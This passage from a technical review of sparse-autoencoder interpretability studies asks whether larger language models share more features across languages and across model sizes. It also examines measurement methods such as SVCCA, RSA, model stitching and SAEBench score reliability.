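The 8B model's dictionary is twice as wide as the 1.7B model's. If the wider dictionary splits concepts more finely, the English list should contain narrower features, such as ones for particular English insults, and these should transfer worse. The larger model did better anyway, so feature splitting is unlikely to explain its lead. The larger model probably understands the weaker languages better, which could explain it. The best layers were also deeper in the 8B model, but it has 36 layers to the smaller model's 28, so some shift is expected even if the same relative depth works best in both.

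### Reasoning about the same problem in six languages

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) gave five models 250 grade-school math problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and had each model write out its reasoning in each language. They partly controlled for skill by keeping a problem only if the model solved it in all six languages. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-3-mini, a 3.8B model from Microsoft.

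They trained their own top-k SAEs on the residual stream, with an expansion factor of 4 and $k = 128$. Their main measure of sharing is the share of the 128 active features that fire in both of two languages:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average number of features active in both languages}}{128}$$

They also tested whether the shared features are interchangeable. For example, while the model was processing its reasoning in Russian, they replaced the values of the shared features with those from its French reasoning about the same problem. They measured how much this changed the model's prediction for the next token, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. To get the disruption per feature, they subtracted the effect of swaps within one language and divided by the number of shared features. If two languages use a feature in the same way, the disruption should be small.

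The two Qwen models are the only pair from one family, and Bogdanov and Huang say that they track each other closely. This table compares the two models in more detail, with layers matched by relative depth. The disruption figures are multiplied by 1,000.

| Relative depth (layers in 1.7B, 4B) | Shared features, 1.7B | Shared features, 4B | Disruption per feature, 1.7B | Disruption per feature, 4B |
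|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% (16, 21) | 11.5% | 15.5% | 42.0 | 7.0 |
| 75% (20, 26) | 17.8% | 24.2% | 27.0 | 12.7 |
| 86% (23, 30) | 30.3% | 37.0% | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 89% (24, 31) | 40.2% | 40.0% | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| about 93% (25, 32) | 49.3% | 42.6% | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| about 97% (26, 34) | 62.4% | 51.4% | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The 4B model shares more features between languages than the 1.7B model up to about 86% of its depth, and fewer near the end. Averaged over all the layers tested, sharing is 27% in the 1.7B model and 28% in the 4B model, so there is no real difference overall.

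The disruption is lower in the 4B model at every depth in the table, which might mean that its shared features are more interchangeable. That would be a gain in abstraction that overlap alone doesn't measure. But another measure gave mixed results. The swap changed the model's most likely next token less often in the 4B model at 61% depth (14.2% of cases against 23.6%) but more often at about 93% (37.8% against 31.4%). The results also come from a different set of problems for each model, 151 for the smaller and 202 for the larger, with only one sampled attempt per problem and language.

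### Differences between model families

In this study, feature sharing across languages varied far more between model families than between the two Qwen models. Gemma 3 4B shared 87% to 96% of its active features between languages, Phi-3-mini 1% to 17%, and Llama 3.2 3B 4% to 6%. Because these models are similar in size, Bogdanov and Huang suggest that architecture matters more than scale.

The Gemma figure probably doesn't measure shared reasoning, because the shared features seem to fire on nearly everything. When both texts have exactly 128 active features, a shared fraction of $\phi$ corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of $\phi/(2-\phi)$, so 90% corresponds to 0.82. Karne found an average of only 0.73 in Gemma 3 27B for the same Serbian sentence in two scripts, which should overlap much more than separately written solutions in, say, German and Chinese. Bogdanov and Huang note that Gemma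 shares about 90% of its features regardless of the problem, and swapping in values from a different problem was hardly more disruptive than swapping in values from the same one.

The method might have caused this. The SAEs were trained on rescaled activations, but the main swapping experiment used activations at their original scale. In a model with massive activations, this mismatch could make the same features fire on every text. When the researchers reran part of the experiment with rescaled activations, the Qwen results held, but layers with little sharing were more sensitive to the change.

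Llama's low figure may also be due to how little data its SAEs were trained on. Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages, so its SAEs had 0.79 million activation vectors to learn from, compared with 5.42 million for Qwen3-4B. The Gemma Scope SAEs that allow a three-size comparison were each trained on 8 billion tokens, far more than either. With so little data, Llama's SAEs may give its German and Chinese solutions separate features that a better-trained SAE would merge.

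The shared fraction also depends on how the SAE is trained. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second, geometry-invariant SAE at each layer, with an extra objective that rewards similar feature activations for reasoning about the same problem. In Qwen3-1.7B, this raised the average shared fraction from 27% to 44%, whereas more than doubling the size of the model changed it by one percentage point.

More sharing of this kind didn't always make the features more interchangeable. Swaps became less disruptive at every tested layer of the two Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of the 16 in Gemma. Yet Llama had the largest rise in the general similarity of feature activations between languages. Most of the size comparisons measure only overlap, so they could show an increase that makes no difference to what the model does.

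### Subject-verb agreement in models of different sizes

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied grammar without SAEs, which avoids the problem of matching dictionaries. They looked for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. If a large model uses the same heads for agreement in Spanish and Russian, it is reusing a general mechanism.

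For each prompt, the model has to supply a verb form, such as the present tense of *hablar* after *yo* (*hablo*, "I speak"). A second prompt differs only in the pronoun, for example *tú* ("you"), which takes *hablas*. The researchers ran the model on the second prompt but replaced the output of one head with its output from the first. If the model shifted towards *hablo*, that head carries information about agreement. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in each language. The researchers measured the similarity of two languages as the correlation between their maps.

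The main experiment covered 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Among languages whose verbs change to match the subject, the average correlation was 0.59, on a scale where 1 means identical maps, but it varied a lot (standard deviation 0.32). Similarity was much lower between these languages and ones whose verbs don't, such as Chinese and Swedish. English fell in between, with maps more like those of the inflecting languages in the third person singular, where it adds an "s", than in other cases. Sharing therefore depended on whether two languages need the same grammatical operation.

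Gidi and colleagues studied the effect of size using 12 models and 16 languages. Three families had more than one size: BLOOM (five models from 560M to 7.1B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen2 (0.5B, 1.5B and 7B). They found no consistent relationship between parameter count and similarity across languages. Similarity rose with size in some families, but levelled off or changed only a little in others. Greater accuracy in a language did not reliably go with greater similarity either.

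This is good evidence against a general law that larger models share more, because it covers three families and doesn't depend on matching dictionaries. But it concerns one grammatical operation, and a model might share concepts such as bridges much more as it grows while handling verb endings in much the same way. The researchers also dropped every prompt that a model got wrong. That makes sense for studying how models succeed, but if small models fail mostly where they haven't learned to share, it removes the cases in which size would matter most.

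### Features that belong to one language

A larger model could gain both language-specific and shared features, so each kind needs its own count. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* counts the language-specific ones, using published SAEs for the MLP outputs of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

A feature counts as specific to one language if it fires on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in that language, and fires less than half as often in every other language. Across 15 languages, 540 of the roughly two million features in Llama 3.2 1B met this definition. Another 503 met the frequency conditions but belonged to two or more languages. Features for one language were concentrated in the middle to late layers, and features shared by nine or more languages in the early to middle layers. Suppressing the features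 for one language mainly hurt the model's predictions in that language.

The same pattern by depth appeared in Gemma 2. But comparing the number of language-specific features in the 2B and 9B models would reveal little about the effect of model size. The 2B model's autoencoders have 65,536 features for each of 26 layers, about 1.7 million in total. The 9B model's have 131,072 for each of 42 layers, about 5.5 million. If the same fraction were language-specific in both, the 9B model would have more than three times as many. A fair comparison would have to use autoencoders of equal width, which Gemma Scope offers at 16,384 features, and report the count per layer.

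The 10% threshold is another problem, because it selects the broadest language features, such as those that respond to English in general, and leaves out rarer ones, such as a feature for a Korean proverb. It also rules out repeating the count with Gemma Scope 2, whose frequency penalty discourages broad features.

### The amount and mix of training text

Sharing also seems to grow with the amount of training text, which differs between the sizes of Gemma. Gidi and colleagues checked this using BLOOM's published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In the 1.7B model, the similarity between languages tended to rise from the 1,000th training step to the 300,000th, though some pairs of languages levelled off early. The number of parameters stayed the same, so training alone can increase sharing.

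The mix of languages probably matters too, though none of these studies trained models of the same size on different mixes. The best hint is that English behaved differently from the other languages when language features were suppressed in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers speculate that because English dominates the training data, its features are more fine-grained and often fall below the 10% threshold. If that is right, a language gets more detailed features when the model is trained on more of it. A model trained mostly on English could have many precise features for English wording and only a few broad ones for Korean, and few of the Korean features would have English counterparts.

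The languages in an SAE's training text can also affect how much sharing is measured. The SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on web text mainly in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, while those for Gemma 2 were trained mostly on English. An SAE trained on very little Korean is unlikely to learn features for Korean wording, so it will reconstruct the model's activations on Korean text from the features it has. This could raise the measured sharing if those features represent concepts, or lower it if the reconstruction is poor. Comparing two sizes of one family avoids this problem if the SAEs were trained on the same text.

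### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer.

| Study | Sizes compared within a family | What has to match between languages | Only cases the model gets right? | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an unnamed smaller model | all features active in a paragraph | no | more sharing |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B | the ten features that best detect toxicity | no | somewhat more sharing |
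| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | features active near the end of a solution | yes | about the same |
| Gidi and colleagues | BLOOM, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, two to five sizes each | attention heads used for agreement | yes | no steady relationship |

Layer depth explains some of the disagreement. Sharing is highest in the middle layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in the toxicity test, but in the math test it rises almost to the end of both Qwen3 models. The math test examines the last stretch of reasoning before the answer, where a model does much the same thing in every language. The features shared most consistently there were for markers such as the punctuation that ends a sentence or the verb that introduces the answer. These are real shared features, but a small model could learn them as easily as a large one.

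The two Qwen models that Bogdanov and Huang compared may also be too close in size to show a trend. They differ by a factor of about 2.4, while Karne's earlier study of Gemma 3 covered a factor of 100. In that study, the overlap between Serbian scripts rose most among the smallest models and hardly at all between 12B and 27B.

A simpler explanation is that much of the apparent increase in sharing with size could come from larger models being better at languages other than English. In the table, the two studies that found more sharing in the larger model used texts whether or not the model could handle them, while the two that found no steady effect kept only the cases the model got right. Karne's results fit this explanation, since the gains came in Serbian and not in English. But four studies are too few to be confident, and the finding that accuracy doesn't reliably predict the similarity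 of agreement heads is some evidence against it.

If skill is the explanation, it isn't clear that researchers should control for it. A model might become good at Serbian by connecting Serbian words to the features it already uses for English, and controlling for skill would then hide the change researchers are trying to measure. They could instead compare a small model with an early checkpoint of a larger one that predicts Serbian text equally well. If the larger model still shares more features between languages, size has an effect beyond skill.

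## Matching the features of a small model to those of a large one

The studies described so far score each model separately and then compare the scores. Other studies look for the small model's features inside the large one. They mostly find that models of different sizes have similar features, at least in their middle layers. Researchers can use a shared feature to follow one concept from model to model, but the similarity is only indirect evidence about abstraction.

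### Pairing features and comparing their geometry

The method comes from Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They run the same text through two models and record how strongly every feature fires on every token. The models must split text into the same tokens so that the activations line up. The researchers then pair each feature in the smaller model with the feature in the larger model whose activations correlate best with its own. For example, a feature in the 2B model that fires on the names of months should pair with the month feature in the 9B model. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens, so features for rare concepts may hardly have fired.

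Some features have no counterpart in the other model, so even their best match is poor. Lan and colleagues therefore drop pairs that fire mostly on punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five strongest tokens share no keyword, and pairs in which several features are matched to the same partner. Typically, only about 20% of the pairs remain.

Lan and colleagues next check whether the surviving features are also arranged in the same way in both models. In the small model, the direction for "January" might lie close to the one for "February" and far from the one for "volcano". The large model's space has more dimensions and a different orientation, but the three features could still have the same relations to one another. To test this, they put the decoder directions of the paired features into two tables, $X$ for the small model and $Y$ for the large one, with each pair in the same row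 of both tables.

The first measure is SVCCA (singular value canonical correlation analysis). It uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the main directions of variation in each table, $U_X$ and $U_Y$. It then looks for weighted sums of their columns that agree as closely as possible across the rows:

$$\rho_j = \max_{a_j,\, b_j} \operatorname{corr}\left(U_X a_j,\ U_Y b_j\right), \qquad \text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} \rho_j$$

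For example, one sum might order the small model's features from informal to formal. If a sum in the large model puts the partner features in the same order, the two sums are highly correlated. Each new pair of sums must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average of the top correlations, and it is 1 if a linear map lines up the two sets of features perfectly.

The second measure is RSA (representational similarity analysis). It takes the distance between every two features within a table and checks whether both tables rank these distances in the same order:

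$$D_{ij}(X) = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert_2, \qquad \text{RSA} = \operatorname{Spearman}\left(D(X),\ D(Y)\right)$$

Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two rankings. RSA is stricter because, unlike SVCCA, it can't stretch or ignore directions to find agreement. Lan and colleagues compare both scores with those they get by pairing the same features at random.

Their main result is that middle layers match best, and that nearly all pairs of layers after the first score far above chance. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Groups of features about one subject also matched. In Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, the 24 paired features for emotions scored 0.83 between the 70M and 160M models, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

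These scores depend heavily on the SAEs. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same Pythia-70M model, changing only the random seed, SVCCA between matching layers averaged 0.376, far below the 0.70 for two Gemma models of different sizes. They attribute the low score to the poor quality of these SAEs, which they trained on 100 million tokens, a small fraction of what EleutherAI and Google DeepMind used for the published SAEs. So a low score between two model sizes could easily come from a poor SAE.

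### Gemma 2 2B and 9B

Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Convergence*, applied the method to more layers of the same two Gemma models. SVCCA peaked at 0.73, between layer 14 of the 2B model and layer 19 of the 9B. Other pairs of middle layers scored 0.64 to 0.71, early layers about 0.35, and layer 39 of the 9B model about 0.37 on average. Random pairs never averaged above 0.034. RSA scores followed the same pattern but were lower, peaking at 0.22 and falling below 0.08 at the edges of the layer range.

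The peak is at about 58% of the small model's depth and 48% of the large one's. These measurements may be too coarse to show whether the larger model finishes the same processing earlier. The tests of concept groups used only layers 2, 6, 10, 19, 25 and 39 of the 9B model. If the main comparison used the same layers, the closest one to the peak at layer 19 was layer 25, at 62% depth, and the true peak could lie anywhere between them.

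Individual features can also match across models when the relations among them don't. Layer 22 of the 2B model and layer 39 of the 9B model had some of the most strongly correlated feature pairs, at about 0.7, even though layer 39 had low SVCCA scores. Features near the output probably fire on the same tokens in both models because both have to predict the same next words.

Son and colleagues also tested groups of features that combine two subjects. Emotions with time scored 0.62 and nature with people 0.63, against 0.13 and 0.17 after shuffling. Countries with people scored 0.03, below its shuffled score of 0.13. They explain the low score by suggesting that the models are unlikely to have grouped these subjects together during training. This isn't very convincing, since ordinary text mentions countries and people together all the time. The layers could also be responsible, because the two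 successful tests compared layer 10 with layer 10, while the failed one compared layer 10 with layer 19. When Lan and colleagues compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, the 21 country features matched poorly too, scoring 0.39, which is not reliably better than chance. But country features matched well in Pythia, at 0.72, so there is no sign of a general problem with countries.

These results don't justify Son and colleagues' conclusion that researchers could build interpretability tools on the 2B model and use them unchanged on the 9B. SVCCA measures similarity only after finding the best linear map, so a tool would at least need that map. And if only about a fifth of the pairs pass the filters, as in Lan and colleagues' comparisons, a high score is little evidence about the rest.

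### Why similarity can't rank two models by abstraction

Comparing the 2B model with the 9B gives the same score as comparing the 9B with the 2B, so a low score wouldn't show which model was more abstract. The score would be high whether both models were highly abstract or both were very literal.

The pairing step has the same problem. Suppose a feature in the small model fires on 100 English tokens about bridges, and its partner in the large model fires on those 100 and on 100 Korean ones. For rare features that are simply on or off, the correlation is about

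$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100 \times 200}} \approx 0.71$$

The two features would count as a good match, although one is shared between languages and the other isn't. If the small model had the shared feature instead, the correlation would still be 0.71. If the text contained no Korean, the correlation would be 1.0 and the difference would not show. Lan and colleagues used English-dominated web text, so their pairing could rarely detect such a difference.

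The filters make this worse because they keep a pair only if the tokens that most strongly activate its two features share a keyword, which favors features tied to particular words. If the large model has a feature for veiled threats, which have no fixed vocabulary, its partner in the small model might be a feature for the word "threat", and the filters could easily discard the pair. They are therefore likely to discard some of the features that matter most for studying abstraction.

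The nesting test for generality could show which of two matched features is broader. In the example, the large model's feature is broader because it fires on 100% of the tokens that activate the small model's feature, while the small model's fires on only 50% of the tokens that activate the large model's. None of the matching studies here computes these two percentages between model sizes, although they could be computed from the same activations.

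The match between the two Gemma models could also come partly from distillation, if both learned to copy the same teacher and picked up some of its internal structure. Distillation can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models also match and EleutherAI trained them without a teacher. But the Pythia models all learned from the same text, which could also make them alike.

A score computed separately for each model can show which model does better. Yang and colleagues, whose method matches entries between databases and formal proofs, also tested it on three sizes of Gemma 2. Given a mathematical statement written for the proof assistant Lean, the method had to find the same statement in another system's notation. This tests surface invariance, because the notation changes while the meaning stays the same. The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the right answer, so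 1 is perfect. For HOL Light, it rose from 0.87 in the 2B model to 0.94 in the 27B model, and for Metamath it rose from 0.65 to 0.74.

That is modest evidence in favor of larger models. But on HOL Light, widening the 9B model's dictionary from 16,000 to a million features raised the score from 0.82 to 0.94, a bigger gain than increasing the model's parameters more than tenfold produced. The larger model may also simply be better at reading formal mathematics.

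### Ten sizes of Pythia and one dictionary

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report a much stronger effect of model size. They compared ten Pythia models, from 14M to 12B parameters, using a single SAE trained on the 12B model. The texts were 26,074 multiple-choice questions, including all the answer options, from the academic benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro. For each question, they recorded the activation vector at the last token.

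The smaller models have shorter vectors, which don't fit the 12B model's SAE. So the researchers found, for each model $m$, the rotation that brings its activations as close as possible to those of the 12B model on the same questions:

$$W_m^{*} = \arg\min_{W} \lVert X_m W - X_{12B} \rVert_F$$

Here $X_m$ has one row for each question, and $W$ can rotate the vectors into the larger space but can't stretch them. A fit with this constraint is called an orthogonal Procrustes alignment. The researchers then passed the rotated activations through the SAE and counted how many of its labeled concepts fired.

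Below 200 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the concepts were covered. Between the 160M and the 410M model, the share jumped by 92.9 percentage points, to about 95%, and it stayed above 98% at the largest sizes. Coverage of biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics jumped at the same point. Business concepts, however, showed some activity in the smallest models but had stable coverage only above a billion parameters. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to store such concepts.

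If that were right, it would be the strongest effect of size in this literature, but the jump more likely marks the size at which a Pythia model starts to resemble the 12B model closely. The SAE contains only the 12B model's directions. A small model with a good physics feature in a different position relative to its other features would score as having no physics feature, because a single rotation can't correct for that difference.

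Sawmya and colleagues' own check of the alignment is consistent with this. They measured how well the rotated activations preserve the 12B model's angles between questions. The correlation was 0.34 for the 14M model and rose sharply from the 410M model onwards, which is also where the concepts appear. They present this as support for the alignment, but it also means that a model's resemblance to the 12B model can't be separated from the number of concepts found in it.

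Sawmya and colleagues applied the same SAE to earlier checkpoints of the 12B model. Between steps 20,000 and 30,000, the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 points, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model is unlikely to have forgotten a third of its concepts and then relearned them. Its directions may instead have temporarily moved away from their final positions, which is one of the explanations the researchers offer.

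The dictionary is also unusually small, with 512 features for a vector of 5,120 numbers, and only 211 of them ever fired during its training. It allows one active feature per question, so it sorts questions into a couple of hundred bins and can't represent a question as a combination of concepts. The researchers chose these settings because they wanted coarse subjects instead of fine detail, and because these settings gave the best label scores. But the one-feature limit could help create a sudden jump. If the activations of a small model all look alike after rotation, only a few features ever fire across all the questions. Once the activations for different questions spread out, nearly every feature can fire at least once among 26,000 questions.

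The labels received little checking. A language model wrote each label from ten questions, then judged whether it applied to ten others, half of which activated the feature. Sawmya and colleagues kept labels with an F1 above 0.9. With ten questions, this allows at most one error, which must be applying the label to a question that didn't activate the feature. A label that gives the right answer on 80% of questions would pass about a quarter of the time. The label "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis" passed with a perfect score, and its feature counts as a chemistry concept.

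### Pythia on both sides of the jump

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs for Pythia 160M and 410M, the two sizes between which the concepts appear. They studied both models at seven points during training, on four layers at similar relative depths. They matched features between consecutive checkpoints of the same model, accepting a match if the activations correlated at 0.5 or more. They ran the same analysis on both sizes but did not match features between them.

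They focused mainly on broad features that stay stable through most of training, which they call carriers. To test how much carriers matter, they switched them all off at once and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats (a unit of information). A higher loss means worse predictions.

| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Share of carriers present by step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
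| Added loss without the carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Added loss without other broad features, less stable in training | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Added loss without narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Share of active features linked to the carriers | 64% | 53% |

The 160M and 410M models each have about 50 carriers, most of them present after the first 1% of training, and removing them does more damage than removing the other groups. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds at both sizes, though narrow features matter more than the less stable broad ones in the 410M model and don't matter at all in the 160M model.

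The study found no sign of a leap in organization between 160M and 410M parameters. That doesn't refute the jump in academic concepts, because the carriers represent different things. They track word forms and the boundaries between bytes in early layers, and how a text is organized in later ones. The study also ignored features that fire on fewer than 0.5% of tokens, which would exclude nearly every feature for a specific subject.

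The lower figures for the 410M model might mean that broad features become less dominant as models grow, but the comparison is uncertain. If they do, that would count slightly against the idea that larger models are more abstract. The analysis failed at the last layer of the 160M model, so that layer contributed no carriers, and the confidence interval for that model's 0.90 runs from 0.51 to 1.26. With an expansion factor of 64, the larger model's dictionaries also have about a third more features.

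### Transferring features with a linear map

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did move features between sizes. A stitch is a learned linear map, plus an offset, that turns one model's activations at some layer into the other model's. They trained one map up from the small model to the large one and another back down:

$$h_{\text{large}} \approx h_{\text{small}} P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad h_{\text{small}} \approx h_{\text{large}} P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}$$

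An extra term in the training loss trains the two maps to undo each other. To test a stitch, the researchers run a text partway through one model, convert the activations, and finish the run in the other model. The table shows how much worse the resulting predictions are than those the second model makes on its own.

| Pair of models | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
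|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | under 1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 11% | 9.1% | under 1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | under 1% | 13% |

Unlike SVCCA, this test gives different results in the two directions. Mapping the small model's activations to the large model's space and back loses almost nothing, while mapping the large model's activations to the small model's space and back loses up to 13%. So the large model's space can hold nearly everything in the small model's activations, but not the other way round. Some of this difference is inevitable, since the large model's activation vector is longer and has to lose dimensions when mapped to the smaller space. The extra information could be abstract concepts or just more facts, and we can't tell which from the losses.

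Chen and colleagues also moved whole SAEs from the small model to the large one. These were clearly worse than SAEs trained directly on the large model. In Gemma 2, they left 0.42 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.21 for the directly trained SAEs. But they worked well as a starting point for further training, and in Pythia they cut the computation needed for a good SAE by 30% to 50%. Many of the small model's features must therefore be close to useful features in the large one.

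Some kinds of feature transfer much better than others. In the few cases the researchers examined, features with a mechanical role kept that role when transferred between GPT-2 Small and Medium. Two features that regulate the confidence of the model's predictions kept their properties, as did one that switches off an attention head. That last feature also gained a new role in the larger model, turning on attention, which the researchers couldn't explain.

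Directions for languages transferred unevenly between Gemma 2 models. The researchers took the direction that makes one model answer in a given language, such as French, and moved it to the other model. For most languages, it worked either about as well as a direction computed in the receiving model or hardly at all. Languages with more text tended to transfer better, as one would expect if sharing depends on how much of a language the models have seen. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

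The researchers then compared structural features with semantic ones, again in GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example changing "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" to "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classified features that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and all others as semantic. They scored each feature's transfer by correlating its estimated contributions to the next-token prediction in the two models.

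Structural features mostly transferred well. Semantic features tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. The semantic group includes any feature that missed even one version for any reason, so some of the failures may be noise.

Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific semantic features, while the structural core stays similar. This would fit Karne's suggestion that larger Gemma models have finer features and count against the idea that concepts become more general with size. But the experiment doesn't test this directly, because the semantic features that failed to transfer belong to the small model, and the experiment didn't examine features that exist only in the large one. GPT-2 Medium could have replaced the missing features with narrower ones, broader ones, or something that a linear map can't reach. To find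 out, researchers would have to check, for each feature that failed to transfer, which of the larger model's features fire on the same texts and what else those features fire on.

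## Whether features in larger models more often have one meaning

Finding a small model's feature in a larger model doesn't show whether the feature has one meaning in either. Researchers were testing whether neurons had one meaning before sparse autoencoders were widely used, and the early evidence suggested that neurons in larger models were less likely to.

### From neurons to features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain what neurons in GPT-2 models respond to. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on texts that strongly activate it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The researchers scored each explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family.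 Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored 0.8 or higher, and most of the rest scored poorly.

Across the GPT-2 family, the scores fell as the models grew, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. This is weak evidence that larger models represent concepts less cleanly, because the scores would also fall if larger models packed more concepts into each neuron, even if every concept had its own clean direction. In another early result, describing neurons by the output tokens they promote generally failed to beat a baseline, which Liu and Deng say is consistent with neurons having several meanings.

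SAEs changed the question because features, unlike neurons, depend partly on the researcher's choices. A low score for a neuron reflects the model or the explanation, but a low score for a feature could also come from a dictionary that is too narrow or poorly trained.

The papers on the Gemma SAE suites each give label scores for only one model size. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues summarize tests with human raters and automatic labels at three layers of the 9B model, which compared types of SAE and showed little difference between them. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues scored only the 1B model.

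### Scoring a label on new text

The most common test comes from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, describe its steps for one feature:

1. Collect 29 passages of 21 tokens each. Twelve contain the feature's strongest activations, seven come from a draw that favors stronger activations, and ten are random.
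2. Show a language model 15 of the passages where the feature fires, with the activating tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description.
3. Give the description to the language model along with the other 14 passages, without brackets, and ask which ones activate the feature. Four come from the activating passages and ten are the random ones.
4. Score the description by the share of the 14 passages that the language model classifies correctly.

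If none of the random passages activates the feature, a language model that always answers "none" gets 10 out of 14 right, a score of 0.71. The useful range of the score is therefore about 0.71 to 1, so any difference between two model sizes would have to show up within a range of four passages. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found an average of 0.839 for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, or nearly 12 correct answers out of 14.

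The test also gives little weight to weak activations. Suppose a feature fires strongly on banks that lend money and weakly on river banks. Most of the activating passages will be about lenders, so the label "financial institutions" could get a perfect score even though the feature has two meanings. Karne checked labels by hand and found that they fit a feature's strongest examples much better than the sentences it missed, which suggests this is a real problem.

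### Probing for a known concept

A probe starts from a concept instead of a feature. The researcher takes texts that people have already sorted, for example by language or by the profession of the person described, and looks for the feature that best separates the groups. A simple classifier then uses that feature alone to estimate the probability that a new text belongs to the group:

$$P(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w f_i(x) + b)}}$$

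Here $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, and training adjusts only the weight $w$ and the offset $b$. Researchers often repeat the test with the best five features. If one feature does almost as well as five, the concept probably has a feature of its own.

A feature can score well and still have other meanings. For example, a feature that fires on both surgeons and butchers would perfectly separate surgeons from teachers in a dataset without butchers. A poor score can also be misleading, because a concept that people treat as one may correspond to several features in the model. Chanin's example is the letter L, which might have separate features for the capital and lowercase forms.

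RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, measures how changing features affects a model's answers. For example, researchers might alter features to make the model give a different country for a city, then check whether its answers about the city's language stay the same. The disentanglement score averages how often the intended change works and how well the other attributes are preserved. RAVEL tests for single meaning more directly than probing does, since a feature that mixes country and language would change both answers. But it covers only facts with clear attributes.

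### Words with several senses

The word "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river. If each feature has one meaning, an SAE should represent the two senses differently and two uses of the same sense alike. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues built a set of tests around such words in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), because reconstruction error and L0 don't measure whether features capture meaning.

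A researcher could run the test on "they sat on the river bank" and "she owed the bank money", and compare the features active on the word "bank". The evidence about the word's sense should come before it, because in a sentence like "the bank was steep" the features on "bank" can't yet separate the two senses. A feature for the written word "bank" would fire for both senses even though it has one meaning, so the test should compare all of the active features or leave out those tied to spelling.

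Minegishi and colleagues found that deeper layers and the attention parts of the model help separate a word's senses. That fits how the model works, since attention brings information about "river" to the token "bank". Their main findings concern the parts of a model, not its size. A larger model might separate senses better because it uses context better, but a fair comparison with a smaller model would need matching layers and sentences that both models understand.

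### How big a difference has to be

Repeating a test on the same SAE gives slightly different scores, because the choice of features or texts changes. Chanin ran each SAEBench test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, he calculated the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95% level:

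$$|\Delta|^{*} = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\, s$$

The factor $t_{0.025,4}$, about 2.78, allows for the small number of runs.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| One-feature probe, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| One-feature probe, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |

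The version of the probing test with 113 datasets is much better for comparing model sizes, because a gain of three percentage points on only five datasets could be noise.

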